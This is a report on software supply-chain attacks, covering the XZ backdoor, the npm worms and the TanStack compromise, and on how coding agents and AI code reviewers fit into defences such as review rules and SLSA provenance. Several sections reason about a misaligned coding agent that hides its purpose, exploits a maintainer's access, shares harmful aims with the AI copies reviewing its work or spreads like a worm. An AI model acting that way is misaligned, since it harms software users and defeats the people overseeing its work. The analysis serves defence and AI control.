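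Distributions can close the gap by building straight from the repository. Arch Linux switched XZ to this method on the day Freund reported the backdoor, and Haiku, another free operating system, made a similar change two days later. GitHub also generates source downloads directly from a repository, and Freund found that those downloads lacked the trigger. Building this way forces an attacker to put the whole backdoor in the repository, where each part leaves a record, but that only helps if somebody reads the record.

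### What a coding agent would and wouldn't need

Jia Tan worked on XZ Utils for 14 months before merging changes alone. Much of that time went into gaining the kind of repository access that a company can give a coding agent on its first day. The social pressure in the XZ case served the same purpose. An agent inside a company doesn't need to apply such pressure, but one trying to influence a stranger's project might, and AI agents have since pressed real developers to accept their code.

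But repository access covers several permissions. An agent can usually propose changes, while Jia Tan could also merge them and, more importantly, prepare and sign the release archives. An assistant running with a maintainer's own logins comes much closer to Jia Tan's level of access than GitHub's restricted Copilot agent does.

Jia Tan gained trust by reliably doing dull work, the kind people give coding agents. Przymus and Durieux warn that language models could make this kind of credibility easier to build. They suggest crediting automated contributions to the tool rather than the person who submitted them, so that nobody gains a reputation from work a machine did. But all copies of a model share one reputation, so a reviewer who has approved a hundred good changes from Claude Code will probably read the next one less closely, even if it comes from a session that has gone wrong.

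Collin was a lone volunteer with a backlog of work. A company has a similar problem when its agents write code faster than its staff can read it, even though it has more money.

Of the XZ attacker's methods, hiding a purpose for years carries over least well to an AI agent. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 could not reliably hide coherent harmful goals across heavy use. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview, because the jump in capability was larger than between earlier models. But an agent may not need to hide its purpose for that long. Jia Tan needed more than a year to get access, while the attack lasted only a few weeks, so an agent that starts with access could skip much of the pretence.

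### Two accounts, or two people

When a project requires approval, the hosting service blocks each change from being merged until someone with the right permission approves it. Separating author from approver prevents people from approving their own changes. Two-person review requires at least two trusted people to agree to every change, so that one dishonest person or one stolen account cannot alter the software alone. SLSA's Source Track grades projects on such controls.

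XZ Utils did not enforce such a rule, since Jia Tan could merge whole batches of changes directly, so it is a poor test of two-person review. The case is still discouraging because one change from February 2024 quietly disabled a security feature, and the repository lists Collin as the person who committed it. The attacker may have forged that entry, but according to the timeline, it is more likely that Collin simply missed the problem. The project had two maintainers at the time, and one of them was the attacker. No approval rule for the repository would have covered the archive.

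Coding agents make it harder to count the people involved in a change. Suppose the volunteer who fixed the invoicing library's dates had asked an agent to write the two lines and then approved them. Two accounts would have taken part, but only one person. GitHub addresses this case by not letting the person who asked its Copilot agent for a change approve that change. If a second agent approves it instead, the author and approver are formally separate, but possibly no person has read the change.

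### How often people notice

Much of the research on human reviewers counts their comments, which is easier than counting the flaws they catch. *SeRe* (2026), a dataset of security-related review comments, summarises earlier work on Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, where 1% of review comments concerned security. *SecureReviewer* (2025) cites a similar result, under 1% of 430,000 comments from open-source communities. These percentages indicate how much attention reviewers give to security, but they are not detection rates, because most changes have no security flaw to comment on.

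*SeRe* summarizes a study by Thompson and Wagner of 3,126 open-source projects. Projects with thorough review had markedly fewer vulnerabilities, while the number of reviewers made little difference. Thorough review may not be the cause, since well-run projects may do many other things well. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a second approver has read the code carefully.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) comes closer to measuring detection by observing developers as they worked with an AI assistant in 14 coding sessions. Only two participants caught security problems that nobody had pointed out. One saw a problem straight away by reading the code, and the other asked the AI whether there was anything else to worry about. The remaining 12 either did not review for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. The study is small, and its participants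 were developers checking code they had just requested, not reviewers told to look for attacks. It therefore fairly represents developers who ask an agent for a change and then approve it.

### How often AI reviewers notice

As recently as 2025, AI reviewers were very bad at finding security flaws. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (2025) tested GitHub's tool on seven collections of deliberately vulnerable code containing hundreds of documented flaws. The tool left fewer than 20 comments in total, mostly about spelling and minor style.

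By October 2026 the results looked very different. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 265 changes from nine widely used projects, including Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. Nearly all the changes had accidentally introduced a real vulnerability, and a few were attempted repairs that left one in place. Each reviewer saw the change, its description and the surrounding code, but not the project's history or the later fix. It got credit only if it explained the actual cause of the vulnerability, so a vague warning about the right line counted as a miss.

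| Model | Vulnerabilities found | Findings per change | Minutes per change | Estimated cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 3.1 | 12.6 | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 3.1 | 3.3 | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 3.6 | 20.8 | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 2.6 | 1.4 | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 2.2 | 5.5 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 1.7 | 2.7 | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | 1.6 | 2.7 | $0.02 |
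| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 2.2 | 11.5 | $3.33 |

The differences among the top four models are too small to be statistically significant. Each model had one attempt per change, and Claude Opus 5.5 graded all the attempts, including its own. When it replaced an older judge, its own result differed on only seven changes, four up and three down.

The study shows that, for a few dollars at most, a current model finds about three quarters of the flaws in a set that got past experienced teams. It can't establish whether AI reviewers are better than people, because the projects merged all 265 changes, so whatever review they had at the time let every one through. A set of flaws that people caught and AI missed would make people look equally good.

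It also doesn't show how many warnings are false. Yang and colleagues gave the models a repaired version of each change as well, and Opus 5.5 still reported problems in 85% of the repaired versions. Some of these may be real problems that nobody has confirmed. But a project that blocked every change with a warning would block most of its changes, so somebody has to decide which warnings matter.

Products built for security review gave mixed results. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Opus 5.5's score from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 changes it completed, but it cost about ten times the typical amount and produced more than eight findings per change. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 sol's score by 8.3 percentage points and cost about five times as much as using the model directly.

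Accidental flaws are an imperfect stand-in for sabotage. *CyberDual* (2026) set AI attackers against AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 85% of the valid planted attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 88%, and GPT-6 sol caught 91%. Under 3% of these attacks went undetected in every review.

Whether a rate like that is good enough depends on how the project responds when it catches a harmful change. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of harmful changes, independently each time, and an agent submits ten of them. If the project treats each catch as an ordinary bug and lets the agent continue, the chance that at least one harmful change gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the project suspends the agent after the first catch, the expected number that get through beforehand is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11, and the project can then search the agent's earlier work for anything the reviewer missed. Responding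 consistently to catches may therefore help more than raising the detection rate by a few percentage points. But it is hard to know when to suspend an agent, because honest programmers and honest agents often introduce vulnerabilities too.

### Claude's code and Claude's reviews

Some companies now have much more AI-written code to review than human-written code. Anthropic reported in a June 2026 paper that, as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its production codebase, up from low single digits in February 2025 (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). Its August risk report again describes Claude's share as a large majority, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Both descriptions of Claude's share come from Anthropic itself. An outside check in 2025, Redwood Research's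 *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, concluded that the share was still below 90% but perhaps already a majority.

The volume of code has also grown. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, which covers the same June paper but has a higher figure in its headline, reports that Anthropic's developers each produced about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, which 130 of its employees put at a median of fourfold in March. But the eightfold figure is the relevant one for reviewers, because they have to read the code whether or not it reflects a gain in productivity.

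Anthropic is unusual, but the practice is spreading. Amplifying (2026) sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on GitHub and found an agent's mark on 17.8% of them, a figure that excludes unmarked agent work. Among 268 merged pull requests in significant repositories, 44% had a human reviewer. Nearly all the work of Cursor and the Copilot agent was reviewed, whereas Codex and Devin merged most of their own.

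In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that requiring a person to review an agent's code is a dead end, because people can't keep up with the volume and start approving whatever looks plausible and passes its tests. An AI reviewer can examine every commit with access to the whole project and its tests. Monperrus would keep people for high-risk changes, new architecture and cases where the AI reviewer reports that it is unsure. This is a position paper with no experiment, and its claim that AI reviewers already serve every purpose of review is stronger than the detection rates support. Its argument about coverage is persuasive, because a reviewer that finds three quarters of the flaws in every change will usually protect a project better than one that finds nearly all the flaws in the few changes it has time to read.

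Monperrus also concedes the main worry, that a model may overlook the same mistakes it tends to make. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code and is also the automatic reviewer, which the company counts among its controls that can block an action before it takes effect. If the writer and reviewer share blind spots, the review adds less protection than its detection rate suggests.

*Broken by Default* (2026) tested whether AI models could spot vulnerabilities in their own code, using 89 samples that a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable. The models recognised 70 of them (78.7%), while CodeQL, a conventional security scanner, found none in the full set of 90. This is mildly reassuring, because it shows that a model can often recognise in review a vulnerability it failed to avoid while writing. However, every sample was vulnerable, so the test didn't measure false alarms, and the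 models knew they were looking for security problems.

Monperrus proposes leaving security approval to models that specialise in security, as a remedy for shared blind spots. To catch defects that a single reviewer misses, Monperrus also proposes having several independent agents, perhaps built on different models, review each change, and merging it only if they agree. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that combining models helps, but less than it would if their misses were independent. In that case Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3, which come from three different companies, would all miss the same change with probability 0.219 × 0.238 × 0.253, or about 1.3%, which is three or four changes out of 265. They all missed 27. All eight models in the study missed 23, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. Shared training data could explain this, but so could flaws that are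 hard to find, or grading that was too strict on certain changes. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

None of this covers a reviewer that sees a problem and approves the change anyway. If a model acquired a harmful aim in training, another copy reviewing its work might share that aim as well as its blind spots. A different company's model is a better safeguard against this than against honest mistakes, because the two models would need to have compatible harmful aims. Monperrus adds that text inside a proposed change could manipulate an AI reviewer, as it can other coding agents.

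A project can now also have each new model reread code that earlier reviewers approved, which would at least shorten the time that a successful backdoor stays hidden. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 sol found 58 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. Collin and others had to go through almost three years of XZ's history by hand before the project could publish clean releases in May 2024.

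## The npm worms of 2025 and 2026

Since September 2025, a family of worms has spread through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. When a developer installs a poisoned package, the worm steals their publishing credentials and uses them to release more poisoned packages. This gives it publishing rights within minutes, whereas the XZ attacker spent more than a year earning the right to publish one package. The npm worms are the clearest real case of software copying itself through a legitimate registry, although each worm was a small fixed program, not an AI agent.

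### From one package to the next

npm has long let a package run a script on a developer's machine during installation. Some popular packages need this to finish setting up, but it also lets a malicious package act before the developer has used it for anything.

Suppose the volunteer who fixed the invoicing library can also publish it, and installs a package that contains the worm while working on something else. The worm finds the npm publishing token stored on the volunteer's computer, logs in as the volunteer, and publishes new versions of the invoicing library and of two other packages the volunteer maintains, each containing a copy of the worm. When another developer installs one of these updates, the worm does the same to that developer's packages.

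The registry works as designed, because every upload comes from an account with permission to make it. A coding agent running with a developer's logins could reach the same tokens the worms use, so the worms are closer to an agent's situation than SolarWinds was.

### Shai-Hulud, September and November 2025

The first of these worms, Shai-Hulud, began with a single package, according to CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025). GitHub, which owns npm, learned of it on 14 September 2025. The security company Socket made it public the next day, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025). The victims included CrowdStrike, one of the companies that investigated the SolarWinds attack.

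The worm looked for GitHub tokens and cloud service keys as well as npm credentials. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reported over 500 compromised packages, while CSA Singapore reported over 180 on the same day. The difference was an early sign of how hard these worms are to count. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* says the company removed more than 500 packages and blocked new uploads that contained recognisable traces of the worm. GitHub thought that without this response the worm could have enabled "an endless stream of attacks".

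A second version followed about ten weeks later. Fortinet dates the first reports to 24 November, and BeyondMachines lists hundreds of affected packages, including some from Zapier, Postman and PostHog. The new version collected more kinds of credentials, changed its behaviour on build machines and could destroy data, according to GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025). GitHub also warned that attackers who hold back some stolen tokens can start a new campaign weeks or months later, so removing the packages does not end the danger.

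Another wave began at the software project TanStack in May 2026. That month, people claiming links to a group called TeamPCP published the worm's source code. They invited others to modify it, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. Copycat attacks followed, including ChainDrop.

### ChainDrop's first four hours

On 4 August 2026 an attacker used the GitHub account of the developer who maintains keyv, a data storage library with about 150 million downloads a week. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, reconstructs the day almost minute by minute. All times are UTC.

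- At 09:02 the attacker pushed a malicious change to keyv's repository.
- At 09:35 the project's own release workflow published the poisoned version. Ten more packages from the same maintainer followed within an hour.
- At 09:38 the first poisoned package from an unrelated publisher appeared.
- At 10:17 somebody posted an urgent public warning in one of the maintainer's repositories, already calling the attack a worm.
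- At 10:39 npm began removing poisoned versions, and by about 11:15 it had restored an older version of keyv.
- By 13:20 StepSecurity had counted 444 affected packages.

The first public warning therefore came about 43 minutes after the first poisoned release, and keyv itself was dangerous to install for about 100 minutes. StepSecurity, which sells monitoring, says its system flagged releases within minutes of publication. Cleaning up the other packages took longer. At 18:10 all 11 of the original packages were back on safe versions, but the newest version of at least two others was still poisoned.

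The Next Web's *A worm tore through npm by making the malware look perfectly legitimate* reports that within two hours ChainDrop had spread to packages from Deliveroo, Qlik, Picsart and ServiceTitan. The total of 444 packages owes as much to how many packages a few credentials could publish as to how often the worm moved from one victim to another. Microsoft explains that with one stolen publishing token, the worm could release a malicious version of every package the token's owner was allowed to publish. Of the 433 packages outside the original 11, 385 belonged to six namespaces, which are groups of packages published under a shared name. ServiceTitan's alone had 141.

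Download figures can mislead in a similar way. At keyv's usual rate, developers and build machines would have downloaded it roughly 1.5 million times in those 100 minutes, but that count includes every version, and many projects stay on an older one.

### Was it 400 packages or 1,300?

Most of the disagreement comes from some sources counting packages and others counting versions, since the worm sometimes poisoned dozens of versions of one package. TechRadar's headline gives over 1,300 packages, but the article quotes the security company Aikido as finding at least 868 packages across 1,381 versions. The Singaporean government advisory *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (CSA Singapore, 2026) correctly applies the figure of 1,300 to versions.

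Sweden's official advisory, CERT-SE's *Ny skadlig kod sprids genom JavaScript ekosystemet* (2026), gives the lower figure of over 400 packages and cites StepSecurity. Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026) reports more than 430. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) includes two counts from a third company, SafeDep, a smaller one of packages it had verified in the registry and a larger one from its monitoring.

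| Count | Packages | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDep, verified | 79 | 353 |
| SafeDep, from monitoring | 353 | 442 |
| StepSecurity | 444 | 2,212 |
| Aikido | 868 | 1,381 |

This explains the 1,300 figure, but the counts of 444 and 868 packages still conflict. Aikido published its count later, which could explain why it found more packages but not why it found fewer versions, so the two companies must have used different methods or seen different parts of the attack. The Hacker News could not reproduce the larger totals from any complete public list. Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack* also found no complete, independently verified list. The evidence supports only a rough figure of several hundred packages.

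### Tensorlake, October 2026

The same worm family reappeared two months later in the software kit that developers use to connect to Tensorlake, a cloud service. Daws (2026), in *ChainDrop supply chain attack injects credential-stealing worm into Tensorlake SDK*, identifies one compromised version, 0.5.144. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) dates the first malicious change, made under a maintainer's name, to the early hours of 7 October. The project's own release workflow published the compromised version a day later, and npm no longer offered it by the time of the report on 8 October.

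The Tensorlake incident was much smaller, with one known poisoned version, though its code could spread in the same way as before. It also gives less reason to trust code review, because the malicious files were on the main branch of a public repository for about a day, long enough for a reviewer to have seen them, and the release still went ahead.

Coding agents also played a minor role in both attacks. The worm added settings files to repositories it could reach, so that opening a project in Claude Code or the code editor VS Code could restart the worm. The tools' ordinary start-up settings launched the program, so no AI model had to make a bad decision. Chainguard notes that both tools, by default, first check whether the user trusts the project.

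### Hidden on arrival, obvious in motion

The ChainDrop attacker disguised the first malicious change as a routine release and kept the libraries working as before, but the spread was easy to notice. Hundreds of new versions appeared within hours from unconnected publishers, and Microsoft found that many of these versions had no matching change in the project's repository. Elastic Security Labs and several other companies identified the campaign the same day.

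SUNBURST and the XZ backdoor stayed hidden for much longer, but neither copied itself. Each new copy of a worm gives somebody another chance to notice it. A slower worm that nobody has found could exist, but the known ones were covert only in that the owners of the infected accounts didn't know what those accounts were publishing, and the public found out within hours or days.

The attackers could apparently accept losing their malicious packages because they wanted credentials, which remain useful after the package that stole them is gone. An AI agent that wanted to keep running would have to remain unnoticed, which these worms never achieved.

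### A program under one megabyte

ChainDrop's main file was only 727,680 bytes. It could run on almost any laptop or build machine where somebody installed the package, and it could copy itself without outside help. Anthropic's multi-terabyte model weights are more than two million times as large. Even if a registry had accepted them, the machines that ChainDrop infected could not have run them.

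A harness without weights could be as small as the worm, so the npm cases are decent evidence that one could spread through a registry. But such a harness would depend on a hosted model that somebody could cut off, whereas ChainDrop got everything it needed to spread from each victim's machine, and npm had to remove the copies one package at a time. In tests of self-replication, models did copy weights between machines, but by a different route.

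In September 2025 npm could block uploads that contained known traces of Shai-Hulud because every copy carried them. Such a filter would have less to match if an agent wrote fresh code for each project. The worms changed only when people rewrote them, although GitHub thought those people were studying the defences and adapting quickly. An agent might therefore be harder to recognise than a worm, but it would be easier to stop by cutting off the resources it needs to run.

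### Credentials that expire

npm's original publishing tokens could stay valid for a long time, which made them worth stealing and storing. After the first Shai-Hulud wave, GitHub said it would retire these older tokens and limit the lifetime of their replacements to seven days. That deals well with an attacker who saves tokens for a later campaign. It does little against a worm that uses a token as soon as it finds one. ChainDrop reached its first unrelated publisher three minutes after the first poisoned release of keyv, and a seven-day token would have been valid for nearly all of the attack.

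Trusted publishing goes further by removing the stored token, so a worm that searches a maintainer's laptop finds no npm token to steal. The maintainer tells the registry in advance which workflow in which repository may publish a package. When that workflow runs, the build service confirms its identity, and the registry checks this against the maintainer's setting and gives the workflow permission to publish for a short time. PyPI introduced the method in April 2023, and npm adopted it in July 2025.

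But the registry now accepts releases from whoever controls the repository. All 11 of ChainDrop's original packages went out through trusted publishing, because the attacker held the maintainer's GitHub account and used the projects' own workflows to publish them. Likhith contrasts this with a March 2026 attack on axios, another popular library, in which the attacker uploaded releases by hand with a stolen token. Those releases could be spotted because they lacked provenance, while ChainDrop's first releases had valid provenance. Trusted publishing is hardly an obstacle for a coding agent that can change the main branch and trigger a release, because the agent already has the access it needs to publish that way.

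Trusted Publishing also had a flaw. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that the company Bloom Security found outsiders could have published malicious versions of more than 1,500 packages without stealing any credentials. Those packages had over 10 million downloads in total. GitHub released a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported the problem.

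### Proving that a maintainer is present

Six days before GitHub learned of Shai-Hulud, attackers used a fake npm website to trick a developer into entering a one-time login code. They then used the developer's account to insert malicious code into at least 18 popular packages (Krebs on Security, 2025). The code was meant to steal cryptocurrency and didn't spread by itself, but the attack showed that one-time codes don't protect users who enter them on a fake page. GitHub planned to replace such codes with FIDO logins, in which a security key or similar device responds only to the genuine website.

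In June 2026 npm added another protection for its most important accounts. If someone changes the email address or logs in with a recovery code, the account can't publish for 72 hours, which gives the real owner time to react. Both measures make it harder to take over an account through the login page, but they don't help much if the attacker already has a working token or a logged-in session. Likhith thinks ChainDrop began with one of these, while Chainguard considered the method of entry still unknown.

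Staged publishing, which npm introduced in May 2026, lets an automated workflow upload a new version, but nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. GitHub explains that this separates the credentials in a build pipeline from the power to release. Neither a stolen token nor control of the workflow would be enough to release a new version. This is probably also npm's best safeguard against a misbehaving coding agent, provided that the agent can't use the maintainer's second factor. However, projects have to turn it on, and a maintainer may approve a release without inspecting its contents. ChainDrop struck about three months after the option became available.

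### Installing without running, and waiting

The other safeguards protect people who download packages, and they work the same way whether a thief, a maintainer or an agent published the bad version. Version 12 of npm's installation program, whose changes GitHub announced in June 2026, no longer runs packages' installation scripts unless the user has approved them. This blocks the step that every wave relied on to spread quickly. In September 2025, the CERT Coordination Center had recommended turning these scripts off, but at the time users had to do it themselves.

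People with older versions of the program remain exposed, as Chainguard pointed out during the ChainDrop attack. The change also does nothing about malicious code that runs only when a program uses the package, or about settings files planted in a repository. The default protects much less if an AI agent can approve the scripts as well as install the packages. According to Adebayo, Bloom found that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on some developers' machines.

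The simplest defence is to wait before installing new versions. Since July 2026 Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, has by default ignored a new version until it is three days old, though it still proposes security fixes immediately. npm's installation program also has a minimum-age setting, which Microsoft recommended after ChainDrop. A three-day wait would have protected projects from the poisoned keyv release, which npm withdrew in under two hours. It would not have helped against XZ or SolarWinds.

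A waiting period works only if somebody finds the problem in the meantime. That is reasonable to expect with the npm worms, because security companies scan new releases automatically and can detect a worm without being infected first. Freund, by contrast, found the XZ backdoor by using the affected software himself. If everyone, including him, had waited three days before installing it, he would probably have found it three days later.

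## The TanStack compromise and what SLSA provenance proves

TanStack is a collection of free libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its npm packages in about six minutes. They went out through the project's own release process with valid provenance. Three months later, ChainDrop's first releases also had valid provenance, but that attacker had taken over a maintainer's account. The TanStack attacker was a stranger to the project, which makes the case a harder test of provenance.

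### Six minutes in May

TanStack's *Postmortem*, which maintainer Tanner Linsley wrote the same day, reports that nobody stole an npm token or altered the workflow that publishes releases. Anyone with a GitHub account can propose a change to a public project. One of TanStack's automated workflows ran these proposals with more access than a stranger should have, and the attacker used that access to get malicious code into later release runs.

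npm received the first batch of packages at 19:20:39 UTC and the second, with another new version of each package, at 19:26:14. At about 19:50 an outside researcher posted a detailed analysis on the project's public issue tracker, at first listing 14 of the 42 packages. TanStack had no alarm of its own. By about 21:00 the maintainers had scanned all 295 of the project's packages and started to mark the bad versions with warnings. They couldn't withdraw most of them, because npm doesn't let publishers remove a package that other packages depend on. Only npm's staff could do that, which added hours during which people could still install the malware.

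The packages contained a version of the Shai-Hulud worm. The worm stole credentials and republished its victims' packages, according to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of the project's security advisory in a public vulnerability database. The security company Mend, cited by VentureBeat, counted 172 affected packages and 403 malicious versions on npm and PyPI within 48 hours. About 130 of those packages were unrelated to TanStack, including some that belonged to the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath.

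### What the worm did to two of its victims

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was one of the first victims. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that malicious code first reached its build machines at 19:21, within about a minute of the first release. The company replaced the credentials it believed the worm had taken, but missed one.

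On the morning of 14 May, someone used that credential to make a malicious commit through one of Grafana's automated accounts, and a few hours later began copying the company's repositories. Grafana's timeline shows no alarm until its security team learned of a ransom demand on 16 May, 49 hours after the commit. The company refused to pay. Most of its code is public, but the stolen copies included private repositories with internal tools and business contacts.

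The review states that nobody altered the codebase, although its timeline includes the malicious commit and a later entry about reversing the intruder's changes. Mandiant, a security firm that Grafana hired to check its findings, made the narrower and probably accurate statement that it found no evidence of tampering in public repositories or in production code that reaches users. The clean-up included security reviews of 1,500 pull requests and a search of 1,200 repositories for signs of tampering. In one critical repository, staff reviewed 2,300 pull requests for unauthorised changes.

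The worm also reached two OpenAI employees' computers. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the worm took a limited number of credentials from internal repositories. Those repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. With a working certificate, a thief could try to pass off a fake app as OpenAI's. The company found no sign that anyone had done so, but it replaced the certificates and gave Mac users until 12 June to update their apps. OpenAI had been rolling out a setting that makes computers wait before installing new package versions, but the two affected computers didn't have it yet.

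### What a provenance record contains

An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, and provenance is an attestation about how the artifact was built. A SLSA provenance record identifies the artifact by its hash, so nobody can attach the record to a different file. It also identifies the builder, which is the service that ran the build, and lists the external inputs that determined what the builder did, such as the source repository and the workflow.

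The build service should sign the record, because a developer who could write it could also falsify it. npm's system uses Sigstore, a public signing service, so projects don't have to keep a long-lived key. The workflow presents a short-lived identity token, and Sigstore issues a certificate for the workflow that the token identifies. Sigstore also keeps a transparency log, a public list of signatures that nobody can edit unnoticed, so a project can look for releases it didn't intend to make. But anyone who obtains the token while it is valid can get a genuine signature in the workflow's name, as the attacker did at TanStack.

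Provenance offers no protection unless someone checks it. Under the SLSA specification, a checker should first verify that a builder it trusts signed the record and that the hash in the record matches the file. It should then compare the repository, the builder and the other build inputs with the values it expects for that package, and reject any input it doesn't recognise.

Suppose an attacker tries to publish a malicious version of the volunteer's invoicing library in three ways. The names are invented, and the records are much shorter than real ones.

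| | Repository | Builder | Workflow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected values | invoice-team/library | GitHub's hosted machines | Release, from the main branch | |
| Upload from a laptop with a stolen token | No record | No record | No record | Reject |
| Build from the attacker's own copy of the code | stranger/library | GitHub's hosted machines | Release, from the main branch | Reject |
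| Malicious code inside the project's own release run | invoice-team/library | GitHub's hosted machines | Release, from the main branch | Accept |

The laptop upload resembles the March 2026 attack on axios, and the last row describes the TanStack compromise. The provenance records for TanStack's malicious packages listed the right repository, the usual GitHub machines and the real release workflow on the main branch. A checker that required the expected builder would have accepted the packages, because that builder had run the build.

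Someone also has to set the expected values. The library's maintainers can publish them, or a checker can accept the values from the first version it sees and flag any later version whose values differ. The specification recommends checking in the registry at upload where possible, since this protects everyone who downloads the package. Checking again at download also protects the user if somebody has tampered with the registry.

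### Three levels of trust in a build

How far anyone should believe a record depends on how well the build service protects it. SLSA grades this with three Build Levels.

Level 1 requires only that provenance exists. The provenance may be unsigned, and SLSA's *Build*, an overview of the levels, calls it trivial to forge. It still catches mistakes, such as building a release from a commit that isn't in the official repository.

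At Level 2, the build runs on a hosted service that generates and signs the record. Anyone who alters the package or the record after the build will break the signature or the match between the two. Forging a record takes a deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one. Level 2 is meant partly to deter employees, who risk being fired or prosecuted if they evade a security control. This reasoning applies poorly to an AI agent, which has no job or savings to lose.

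Level 3 protects the build while it is running. The build service has to isolate each run from every other run, even within one project, and keep the signing secrets away from the steps the project's developers define. Users then trust the build service instead of trusting, as they do under Level 2, every developer who can influence the pipeline, including any coding agent with a developer's access.

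Even Level 3 doesn't cover a malicious administrator of the build service, or an attacker with an administrator's powers, so the SolarWinds intruders, who controlled a build server, might have defeated it. It also doesn't restrict what developers ask the service to build. The specification describes the aim as ensuring that "a well-intentioned build runs securely".

### The argument over Level 3

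On the day of the attack, Kurmi (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity, reported that the packages carried "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations". Kurmi called this the first documented npm worm to produce malicious packages with valid attestations. VentureBeat and others repeated the Level 3 description, which made it sound as if the attack had beaten SLSA's strongest build protections.

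The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but the level was wrong. npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2, and the system that built TanStack's packages failed three of the isolation requirements for Level 3:

1. One build must not be able to put false entries into a cache that another build uses. A cache is a store of files that builds keep so that they don't have to download or produce them again.
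2. A build must not be able to reach the build service's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance.
3. One build must not be able to persist in, or influence, the environment of a later build.

The SLSA project has an interest in defending its standard, but the specification supports its position because version 1.2, released six months before the attack, already contained all three requirements. A package also can't prove its own level. Each checker keeps a list of the builders it recognises and the highest level at which it trusts each one, so a builder can claim Level 3 while a cautious checker trusts it only to Level 2. "Valid Level 3 provenance" therefore depends on both the signature and the checker's judgement of the build service.

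Kurmi's warning still matters in practice, because a user who had heard that valid provenance means a safe package would have checked TanStack's malicious releases and found valid provenance.

The SLSA project argues that a Level 3 build system would have prevented this attack by stopping malicious material from passing from one run to another through the cache. That seems right, but SLSA doesn't cover the workflow mistake that let a stranger's code run with TanStack's privileges, and the same mistake can expose credentials in other ways. The SLSA project also concedes that an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted builder can still produce provenance that passes every check.

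To reach SLSA Level 3 on GitHub, developers have to call a shared workflow that somebody else maintains instead of writing their own, so whoever controls that workflow becomes the one to trust.

heise's *After cyberattacks* notes that GitHub had been warning for years about the kind of workflow that let the attacker in. The article reports that TanStack removed that workflow's trigger, switched off its caches and pinned the outside tools its workflows use to exact versions. TanStack also planned to require an automatic scan of workflow files and to name owners for the folders that contain them.

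In June GitHub changed its defaults for all projects. Less trusted workflows can no longer modify the cache they share with other workflows, and GitHub's standard tool for fetching code no longer fetches outsiders' code in the situations attackers most often exploited, unless a project opts out. These changes matter more than TanStack's own repairs because they also protect projects whose maintainers never read about the attack. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* reports that developers and security researchers said many organisations didn't know workflows shared a cache.

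### Packages from a run that failed

Two release runs published 84 malicious package versions to npm, yet GitHub recorded both runs as failed. The malicious code had broken TanStack's tests, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step, but by then the code had used the workflow's identity to publish the packages itself.

Ordinary provenance tools don't check whether a run succeeded. The SLSA project suggests an alert for any package that appears during a failed run. According to TanStack's postmortem, the first run ended at 19:20:47, eight seconds after npm received the first batch. An alert at that moment would have come about half an hour before the public warning and more than five minutes before the second batch.

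The alert would still have come too late for Grafana. The malicious code was running there by 19:21, and nobody could have read the alert and had the packages withdrawn by then, especially since withdrawal depended on npm's staff. A rule that held every release until its run had finished successfully would have blocked both batches automatically. Staged publishing, the npm option that requires a maintainer's approval, would also have stopped them if the maintainer refused unplanned releases.

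TanStack considers the broken tests lucky and thinks a more careful attacker could have published unnoticed for hours longer. If the tests had passed, an alert for failed runs would not have fired, but there would still have been other signs. Most of the affected packages had not had a genuine release since 15 March, and then each received two new versions about six minutes apart. A maintainer who got a message for every release would have known at once that something was wrong.

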